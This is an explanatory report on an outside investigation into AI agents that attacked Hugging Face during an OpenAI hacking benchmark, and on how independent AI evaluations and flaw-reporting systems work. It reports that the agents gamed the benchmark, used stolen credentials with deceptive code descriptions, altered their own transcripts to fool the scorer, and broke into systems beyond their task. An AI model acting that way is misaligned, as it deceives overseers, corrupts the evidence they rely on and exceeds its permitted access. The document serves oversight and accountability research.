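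OpenAI asked for that last question, and the answer is that the test, ExploitGym, was partly to blame. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the way the instructions require. An agent assigned one of those targets has a strong reason to look for a way to cheat.

The original plan allowed two days. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day, they also received a full copy of the board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and the reassembled board contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also interviewed about eight OpenAI researchers during this period, and nine over the whole investigation.

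On 1 August the investigators sent OpenAI a draft saying they could not draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was. Two days later they proposed a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the broader set, explaining that the full data would take substantial extra time to assemble.

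During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured the gaps in the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of these to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six. Because six out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 16% to 68%, OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for missed matches. The first 285 or so transcripts therefore lacked about 70% of the relevant activity.

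OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a much simpler search, which left less to the company's judgement. This search looked for any ExploitGym agent that used one of the two models involved and had interacted with the main message board between 7 and 13 July. Allowing for overlap, the team now had about 1,300 transcripts.

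The new material changed the report considerably. It let the investigators match messages to their senders and readers and so reconstruct how the large joint projects had developed. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board and that they had taken for a project stage, was part of an agent's name. That agent had handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Most importantly for anyone relying on transcripts as evidence, the investigators discovered that agents had altered some of them, which a report published after the planned two days would have missed.

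### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators repeated their completeness test on the larger dataset. They again drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had an AI model search every transcript for the action that had posted each one. The model found the exact action for 93. For six more, it found the agent that had probably written the message or a script that posted it, but not the moment of posting, in some cases because the transcript ended too early. One message remained unexplained. (The rows of the investigators' table add up to 101, so they seem to have counted one of the intermediate cases twice, which makes no difference to the result.)

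The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board that week. They estimated that the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of the activity, because many had gaps.

A sample of 100 messages narrowly supports the first figure of "over 95%", but "well over" goes slightly further than this sample can justify by itself. Matching 99 of the 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of 94.6% to just under 100%, using the exact binomial method. If 5% of all messages came from authors missing from the dataset, the probability of finding no more than one unmatched message in a sample of 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹, or about 4%. If 3% did, the probability would be about 19%. The 93 exact matches give an interval of 86% to 97%, so the recorded share could also be a little below 90%. The board held around 63,000 individual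 messages, so even a 5% gap would be roughly 3,000 of them.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the AI model that did the matching, which could have attributed a message to the wrong agent. The investigators had some protection against such mistakes, because an exact match requires finding the command that posted the message.

A bigger limitation is that the test counts messages rather than agents. Fifty missing agents that had each posted five messages would account for only 0.4% of all messages, and a random sample of 100 messages would include none of theirs about two-thirds of the time. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would not show up, because OpenAI's search selected only agents that had used it. The investigators also found signs that agents had exchanged some messages elsewhere, though they believe these were a small minority.

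Both sets of records also came from OpenAI. The test shows that the transcripts match the message board, but it can't reveal activity missing from both. A random sample of the actions in Hugging Face's logs would have been a stronger test, because OpenAI never controlled those logs. It would also have measured how much of the attack the investigators covered, which matters more than how much of the conversation about it they covered.

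### AI analysts and altered transcripts

A team of three could not have read all the transcripts. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). One million tokens of ordinary English is about 750,000 words, which takes around 50 hours to read at normal speed. At one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read.

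The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI donated about $400,000 worth of computing for this work, and the investigators took no fee. The agents searched the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of which the team had no time to read. The investigators concentrated on passages the agents had picked out, along with some random samples.

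The analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

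GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. The number of agents on the board is still fairly reliable, because a simple text search can establish it. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is much less reliable, because it depends on a model whose readings had already proved too charitable. Hugging Face also analysed its own logs with AI, but it used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from another developer, after commercial models had refused to process the attack data. Having a second, unrelated model read a sample of OpenAI's transcripts would have given some protection against errors or deception in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis.

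The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had altered the record of its actions. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators already knew about. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and they were trying to fool it. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning never mentioned deceiving human investigators, but the altered records were misleading regardless of the intended reader.

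The known alterations were small and easy to spot, but this is only mildly reassuring because a skilful one would be harder to find. The investigators argue that if agents had made extensive, well-hidden changes, there should also have been intermediate cases, and they found none. The argument is reasonable, and the agents' messages to one another support it. The agents discussed their tests at length, and the investigators noticed no message reporting a more ambitious success, although they didn't search thoroughly for one.

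The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control over Artifactory to make editing or deleting messages relatively feasible. The investigators had no transcripts from that day. They thought it unlikely that agents had changed much, because the agents had little reason to, but they could not rule it out.

In future incidents, it would help investigators to have a second record kept where the agents cannot reach it. Hugging Face's logs served that purpose for part of this attack, but the investigators had no outside record for comparison when activity never left OpenAI's systems.

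The team was able to check its timeline independently. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and their estimates were within a few minutes of the real times, although an estimate could be off by hours in stretches with few clock readings.

### How independent the investigation was

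METR and Redwood worked under terms that an air-accident investigator would not accept. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed the questions with them and supplied the data. It could also remove any non-public information from their report, except a general description of the scope and terms. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can compel an airline to hand over records, chooses its own questions, and publishes its conclusions without the airline's approval.

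The restrictions on scope had the greater effect. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well it had responded, or how much damage the agents had done. They also left out three questions that METR had earlier said such an investigation could cover: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

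OpenAI sensibly shut down the main model, so the investigators couldn't re-run the attack with altered evidence, a test AISI and Anthropic had run on Mythos 5. They could describe the agents' reasons for attacking, but they couldn't test whether those reasons actually caused the attack.

Redaction was less of a problem for readers, though some of the cuts make the findings harder to check. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the rest. They also first calculated that, because of system resets, the transcripts were missing 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the board. They later lowered this estimate to between 3 and 4%, but OpenAI removed the reasons for the change, so readers can't check them. OpenAI also removed some context about how the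 main model had been trained and used, though it discloses in its own technical report that it had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. That training is highly relevant to why so many of the agents joined in.

The investigators sent OpenAI several drafts, and its comments led them to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone, as well as to make corrections and redactions. They acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims, and argue that OpenAI's openness set a strong precedent.

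The outside investigators can reasonably defend the access they had. OpenAI invited them in during its own investigation and gave them unredacted transcripts that outsiders almost never see. When OpenAI's own larger test confirmed that the first dataset was badly incomplete, it invited the team back and provided more. Air-accident investigators also depend on companies, since manufacturers and airlines lend engineers to the Safety Board's inquiries. The Board keeps some evidence private too, including cockpit audio recordings, but it decides for itself which parts of a cockpit transcript are relevant enough to publish.

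The footnote is harder to discount, because readers cannot tell which decisions it refers to. The investigators offered some reassurance by describing how incomplete the early data had been, listing the subjects they had not been allowed to examine and giving examples of their own errors. A report meant to please OpenAI would not have needed to include any of this. Their positive findings deserve considerable trust, but the absence of criticism of OpenAI's management is not evidence that management acted well, because the agreement ruled that subject out.

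OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. CrowdStrike's role was to assist OpenAI's lawyers, so it was a second-party reviewer at best.

### METR's other reviews

As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its planned reviews of the Anthropic and AISI incidents, so Anthropic's revised explanation of why its models attacked real systems and AISI's account of its faulty test have not been examined in a published outside investigation like the one at OpenAI.

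On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a U.S. Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. His testimony, published by METR as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), discussed the Hugging Face attack and wider patterns across the industry.

METR's review of 20 October is the closest it has come to a public assessment of Anthropic's conduct. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined one part of a document Anthropic wrote in August about the risks from its models. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it on that document alone, so it cannot replace reading the transcripts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions. They started the review before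 Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expect later reviews to have different terms.

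## Who decides what independent evaluators may publish

Anthropic could have blocked METR's October review, and readers know this only because METR told them. Outside assessments of AI companies, like this one, usually rest on private agreements, so how far readers can trust the results depends partly on the terms. The agreement sets which questions the evaluators may ask, which records they may see, and who pays. The company normally keeps the right to redact confidential information, and sometimes to veto the whole text. Trust also depends on whether the evaluators may tell readers that something is missing, and whether a company can drop out without anyone else noticing.

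A narrow scope can hide as much as a veto, even though a veto sounds worse. The scope of the Hugging Face investigation, for example, excluded OpenAI's safeguards.

### Five METR assessments

METR usually publishes its terms along with its conclusions. Four of the five assessments below cover only Anthropic, and the one from May covers four companies.

| Published | Subject | What METR could see | Company's control over the text | What the company removed |
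|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, an internal review, answers to questions | Publication review under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing |
| March 2026 | The same kind of report for Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to questions | Redaction and veto | Details in one minor point |
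| May 2026 | Risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal models with their raw reasoning, other non-public information | Redaction, but no approval of the final report | Some supporting details |
| October 2026 | One section of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal report only | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| November 2026 | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Staff and internal data, over eleven weeks | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

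The October 2025 reviewers had to take a lot on trust, even though they could read the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that the reviewers asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous capabilities. METR could not publish the answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that someone might notice a false one, and it asked to interview employees who had not yet seen them. By the time the review came out, METR had conducted one such interview, with a volunteer. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence that the answers were accurate.

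METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. A reviewer who saw only the finished text would have had no reason to doubt the first answer.

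Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its planned redactions. METR judged them by their scope, whether the stated reasons were right, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It used the same criteria in March 2026, when Anthropic made five redactions to its report on Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one passage marked as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also concluded that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. Readers of the public version could not have identified these small problems.

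The March terms gave Anthropic a general veto. METR said this was because the review process was still a pilot. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which weakened the veto because people would have known to ask about a review that never appeared. METR also published two versions of its review, one of Anthropic's 11 February draft and one of the revised 3 March report. The later version drops two significant and six minor objections, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic answered. In 2025, METR had given only the totals, which fell from six significant and 17 minor objections in an earlier draft to three and nine in the published one.

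METR wrote in March that it wanted companies to be able to request redactions but not veto publication. No company had the right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May. METR sent the participants a draft a week beforehand, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could still stop unwelcome findings by leaving the pilot silently, for any reason. Four companies stayed to the end, and readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left.

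Anthropic again had a veto in October, because it had engaged Jurkovic and colleagues under older terms. They made small changes to the wording and the method after the company commented on the draft. In the November assessment, the problem was redaction instead of a veto. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. They saw far more than any earlier reviewers of Anthropic's reports, but could publish a much smaller share of it. A review without redactions is therefore not necessarily more open, since its reviewers may have seen little that the company wanted to hide.

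### Reading a redaction summary

METR now opens many of its reports with a redaction summary statement, which explains what the company could remove, whether it removed anything, and how much the conclusions depend on the missing material. Under the approach to risk assessment that METR published on 14 October 2026, METR had the right to disclose in its November work whether the company had removed anything and how much the conclusions depended on it.

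METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

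Readers of a report like this still know that the company did not prevent METR from stating its main conclusions, and they know roughly what is missing. If the published evidence seems to support a weaker conclusion than METR's, then either METR based its stronger conclusion partly on the redacted evidence or it interpreted the published evidence differently. But readers can't repeat the reasoning, so they have to treat the conclusion as expert testimony. METR's description suggests that this is a serious loss, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Outside experts might have interpreted it differently.

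On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which makes the milder statement that it describes every redaction important to its conclusions. METR had read the private version of Anthropic's August report for this work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the public version described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of Anthropic's research. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two, and the company added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence was defensible, but it left out Anthropic's doubt about whether the speed-up had passed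 two, and only someone with the private text could have noticed.

A redaction summary also depends on the evaluator's judgement of what is important. METR stated in May that, except where its report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. In a footnote, METR calls this a subjective judgement and says that companies had removed a number of interesting supporting details without any note in the text. Readers with different questions from METR's may have wanted those details.

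A bigger gap is that a company has no need to redact information it never put in the report, so a finding of "no important redactions" can be true of a report that contains very little of the evidence behind it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised. Anthropic asked for no comments on specific redactions, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that the reviewers did not assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Similarly, in March they had judged the five marked redactions but not the information that Anthropic had shared only in private correspondence.

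### Anthropic's offer of employee-like access

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that their access to internal tools and systems roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues on that team. Anthropic gave up its veto over what the METR staff publish, but can still require them to remove certain categories of information.

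That last restriction is narrower than the one METR described three weeks later in the November assessment, which allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. Work on that assessment had started in August, which may explain the difference. If it doesn't, the promised categories provide little protection, because almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping evidence from the public. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see the evidence and publish "reasoned conclusions" along with whatever evidence they can share. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

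The first reason is strong when the evidence includes a way around a safeguard or the details of an unfixed vulnerability. Giving outsiders such material also creates a risk, because attackers may target the evaluator instead. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and later someone systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that neither incident gave anyone access to sensitive information.

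Commercial sensitivity is harder for outsiders to weigh. Anthropic can argue that helping its competitors move faster would make AI development more dangerous, and the wording of its November redactions fits that argument. But the same redactions protect its business. IT之家 notes that Anthropic was planning to go public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion and was under pressure to reassure investors that safety problems would not disrupt its plans. A company in that position has reasons to prefer that trusted evaluators publish their conclusions without the evidence, whether or not the secrecy makes anyone safer.

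Access helps evaluators find out more. Someone with a laptop inside the company can look for records that nobody thought to offer, which addresses the main weakness of the first visit to OpenAI in July. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, added that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reports. Redaction makes repeating tests difficult, because an outsider can't repeat a test on data that only six people and the company have seen.

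Anthropic's offer does not bind other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea of embedded evaluators in September, but IT之家 reported on 19 October that OpenAI had not announced a plan of its own. OpenAI has given outsiders access for narrower work. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and METR published the results on 22 October.

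### Funding and personal ties

Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Its funding comes from individuals, charities and some government bodies, including AISI. In August 2026 METR reported funding commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. AI companies do give it free use of their models. For the November assessment, METR used most of this access to analyse Anthropic's data, so it looks more like a research expense than a fee. But METR also uses tokens and access from AI companies for its general research and engineering, and losing them would make its work harder.

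Anthropic has a much more conventional arrangement with Accenture, the consulting company it named as an embedded evaluator in September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, neither of which yet exists for this purpose. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. Anthropic's October criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture would survive the loss of this contract, but unlike METR, it has a financial interest in Claude's reputation.

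METR's conflicts of interest are mostly personal. It has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Its policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Readers can take a disclosed conflict into account, but they can't work out from the disclosure alone how much to discount a report.

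METR has been more specific about its need for good relations with the companies. It offered the silent exit in the May pilot partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weakly supported criticism is normal editorial caution, but an evaluator that avoids comparisons withholds useful information from readers, such as which of four companies has the weakest safeguards.

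### Whether an evaluator without authority is a check

Some critics think better terms would not solve the problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few people, and could lose any authority it has if Anthropic chose to take it away. Gyges was criticizing an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which proposed that embedded evaluators should verify whether companies keep their safety commitments, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

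Gyges compares METR with accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges suspects that by this standard METR would have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. METR's published reviews are some evidence against the charge that it goes easy on its friends, since they include findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In November METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Still, readers cannot tell from a published review what a friendlier evaluator chose to leave out, and accountants follow strict rules on personal ties for the same reason.

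Staffing figures for METR's November assessment support the complaint about staffing. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. That can be enough to answer one well-chosen question, but not to supervise a company continuously.

Gyges is most convincing on authority. Bank supervisors have legal powers to demand records and order changes, and a bank can't refuse them entry. Anthropic invited METR and can withdraw the invitation. The comparison with banking also weakens Anthropic's case for confidentiality. In the United States, supervisors' findings about individual banks are mostly secret, which is tolerable because the supervisors can act on them. METR can't order anything, so nearly all its power comes from publishing, and each redaction reduces that power. METR itself, in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's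 auditing role*, denied ever intending to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Gyges published the criticism a month before Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's reports. Giving up the veto answers part of the criticism, because Anthropic would now have to end the arrangement, rather than quietly block a report, to silence the team completely. Ending it would be embarrassing after such a public promise, but the prospect of embarrassment restrains a company less than law does, especially when few people are paying attention.

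Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face investigation, objects to the talk of verifying and auditing for a different reason. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there is not yet much to verify, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Evaluators of AI risk lack the kind of agreed standards that accountants use to check a company's books, so they have to decide what would count as evidence. Cotra thinks outsiders should be able to examine those decisions.

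Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgment on every hard scientific question. Companies could learn enough about each other's safety methods to try them on their own systems, which they rarely manage in private because of legal and competitive barriers. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development, could join the discussion. Publication would also expose weak evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. This applies to METR as much as to anyone, and it is the best answer to Gyges's worry about personal ties, because an evaluator's friendships matter less if readers can inspect the evidence.

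The November assessment, published six weeks later, fell well short of this standard. That doesn't refute Cotra, who accepts that intellectual property will make some redactions unavoidable and that even the Hugging Face report left out the investigators' prompts and code. But Anthropic redacted evidence because competitors might learn from it, which is what Cotra wants them to do. On many subjects a company can avoid this conflict, for example by describing how it monitors its agents without revealing how it trains them. The disagreement is hardest to settle when the question is how fast a company's research is going, as it was in November, because the evidence consists largely of the details a competitor would most like to have.

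Security incidents are usually closer to the monitoring case. After removing victims' names and working exploits, an evaluator can often publish what an agent did, which controls failed and how long the company took to notice. Cryptographic methods could prove that a hidden record existed on a certain date and has not changed since, though not that the evaluator interpreted it correctly. Anthropic's reasons for the November redactions would therefore not justify redacting METR's planned review of the four break-ins as heavily.

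### Powers that do not depend on a company's consent

In November 2026 a UK parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted report. The company can refuse a request, but British parliamentary committees can also formally order people to produce documents. They have trouble enforcing such orders, especially against people abroad, and both METR and Anthropic are based in California. Committees have occasionally succeeded, as in 2018, when a House of Commons committee investigating Facebook made an American businessman visiting London hand over internal Facebook documents, and then published many of them. That precedent may worry a company more than the request does, because once a committee has a document, Parliament decides what becomes public, regardless of the redactions the company negotiated with the evaluator.

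Illinois will instead require audits by law. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes a state law signed in July, the first in the country to require large developers of advanced AI to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Developers covered by the law will not be able to refuse an audit or silently leave one halfway through, as the companies in METR's May pilot could. Financial audits, which are also mandatory for some companies, show problems that could remain. Companies listed on American stock exchanges pay their own auditors, and critics of Anthropic's plans for embedded evaluators have pointed to the conflicts of interest in that industry. Financial auditors also keep their working papers private and publish an opinion a few pages long. If AI audits follow the same model, the public will regularly learn the auditors'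 conclusions but will not see the evidence that Cotra wants outsiders to see.

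## Where flaws and incidents are reported and what is verified on arrival

Most people who find a weakness in an AI model have neither the legal backing that auditors in Illinois will have nor an invitation from the developer, as METR had from Anthropic. Suppose a researcher discovers a phrasing that makes one company's chatbot ignore its safety rules, and suspects that it would work on rival chatbots too. The researcher can show what the model did, but can't search the company's logs to see whether anyone has already used the phrasing to cause harm. The researcher has to report the weakness to someone who can confirm and fix it.

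### Finding the right inbox

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found 96 AI vendors that offered no way to report a vulnerability, not even a security contact's email address. Seven more accepted reports about their other software but refused any about AI. Tripadvisor declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible, and the bank Nubank called reports about its language-model applications temporarily out of scope. Many other companies used bug bounty platforms, which collect reports for companies and often pay the finders. The platforms had added AI categories to their forms, but the companies' policies still didn't mention AI, so a researcher could file a report without knowing whether the company would consider it.

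The biggest developers have too many reporting channels. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that OpenAI's form for objectionable content and its form for security flaws can cover the same problem. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. The forms also vary widely in length. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, four of them compulsory. The form run by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, has 53 fields, of which 15 are compulsory.

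When a report arrives, the developer usually tries to reproduce the flaw, sometimes after a bounty platform has screened the report. The developer is the obvious choice for this because it knows exactly which version of the model was running and can look up the conversation. But the finding also embarrasses the developer, and outsiders seldom learn what it concluded. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes two common outcomes, neither of which guarantees a fix: the finder emails the developer discreetly and the report disappears, or the finder shames the company on social media.

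When a researcher reports a flaw to one AI developer, rival companies probably won't hear about it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The researcher therefore has to contact each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to tell a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

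Nine of the 12 systems have some route to making a report public, but finders may also have their own rules about timing. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It counts a problem as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could use it to do near-term harm, and a feasible technical fix exists. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. A phrasing that got a chatbot to comply with almost any dangerous request would count as a security vulnerability, but one that only made it insult people presumably would not.

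### A standard report and somewhere to send it

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed a different system, with a standard flaw report, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a new Disclosure Coordination Center. As Longpre and Appel describe it, the centre would pass each report to everyone who might need to act on it, including training data suppliers, developers, the companies that host the models and those that build products on them. It would also set the delay before publication and handle requests to extend it, so a company that wanted more time would have to persuade the centre rather than the finder.

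Nobody has built the centre, but some of the same people released the form, FLARE-AI, as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine whether the form classifies the report as an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions follow.

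A FLARE-AI report has only six compulsory fields, according to the paper's technical appendix: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. Reporters can leave out the steps to reproduce the flaw, figures on how often it occurs, files of evidence, and an identifier that would let the developer find the session in its logs, so a complete report can contain nothing that would let anyone check it.

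The form's developers made that choice deliberately. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI companies, 14 academics and four people from bodies that coordinate the repair of software flaws. People who receive reports wanted more detail, but people who write them warned that a long form would put reporters off. Some security researchers also tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. These tests helped remove confusing wording, but they don't show that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave that for later research.

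A specimen report in the paper shows why a person still has to read incoming reports. It describes an attack in which researchers recovered part of the internal weights of OpenAI models. The affected system is listed as GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the results in the description are for other models, ada and babbage. The question about harm is also answered yes, although the report says the flaw was found through testing. These answers matter because the software uses them to choose recipients, and a report of actual harm can go to incident databases. The specimen also gives the width of one internal layer as 1,024 numbers in ada and 2,048 in babbage. OpenAI knows the true figures, so it could have confirmed or rejected the finding almost at once.

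FLARE-AI doesn't verify reports or store them centrally. It produces a file in a standard format, which the reporter can keep or send to chosen recipients. At the July release, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. One route leads to the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles software vulnerabilities. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's experts review each report that arrives this way and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE number. For the researcher with the suspicious phrasing, this route is the most useful part of the system because the experts don't work for any of the chatbot companies and can contact all of them.

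Whoever reads the reports has limited time. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told WIRED that reporting schemes have to manage large numbers of reports, many of them minor, and need credible organisations behind them. Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, also describes a bill introduced in the US Congress in June that could supply some of that credibility. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarises it as a voluntary reporting programme and national database under NIST, the US standards agency. Maintainers of ordinary software already receive a flood of AI-written reports, and an AI agent could easily fill in a form that takes six answers.

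### Why legal protection affects what gets checked

Testing a model's defences often violates its terms of service. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrated flaws. A related study of seven leading developers, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, found that none fully protected outside researchers.

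A banned researcher loses access to the model and so can't repeat the test, answer the developer's questions about it or find out whether the fix works. The threat of a ban also influences which tests people run. If researchers avoid the subjects most likely to get them suspended, such as hacking and biological weapons, a lack of published flaws in those areas is weak evidence that the models are safe. Anonymous reporting would help, but only three of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey allow it.

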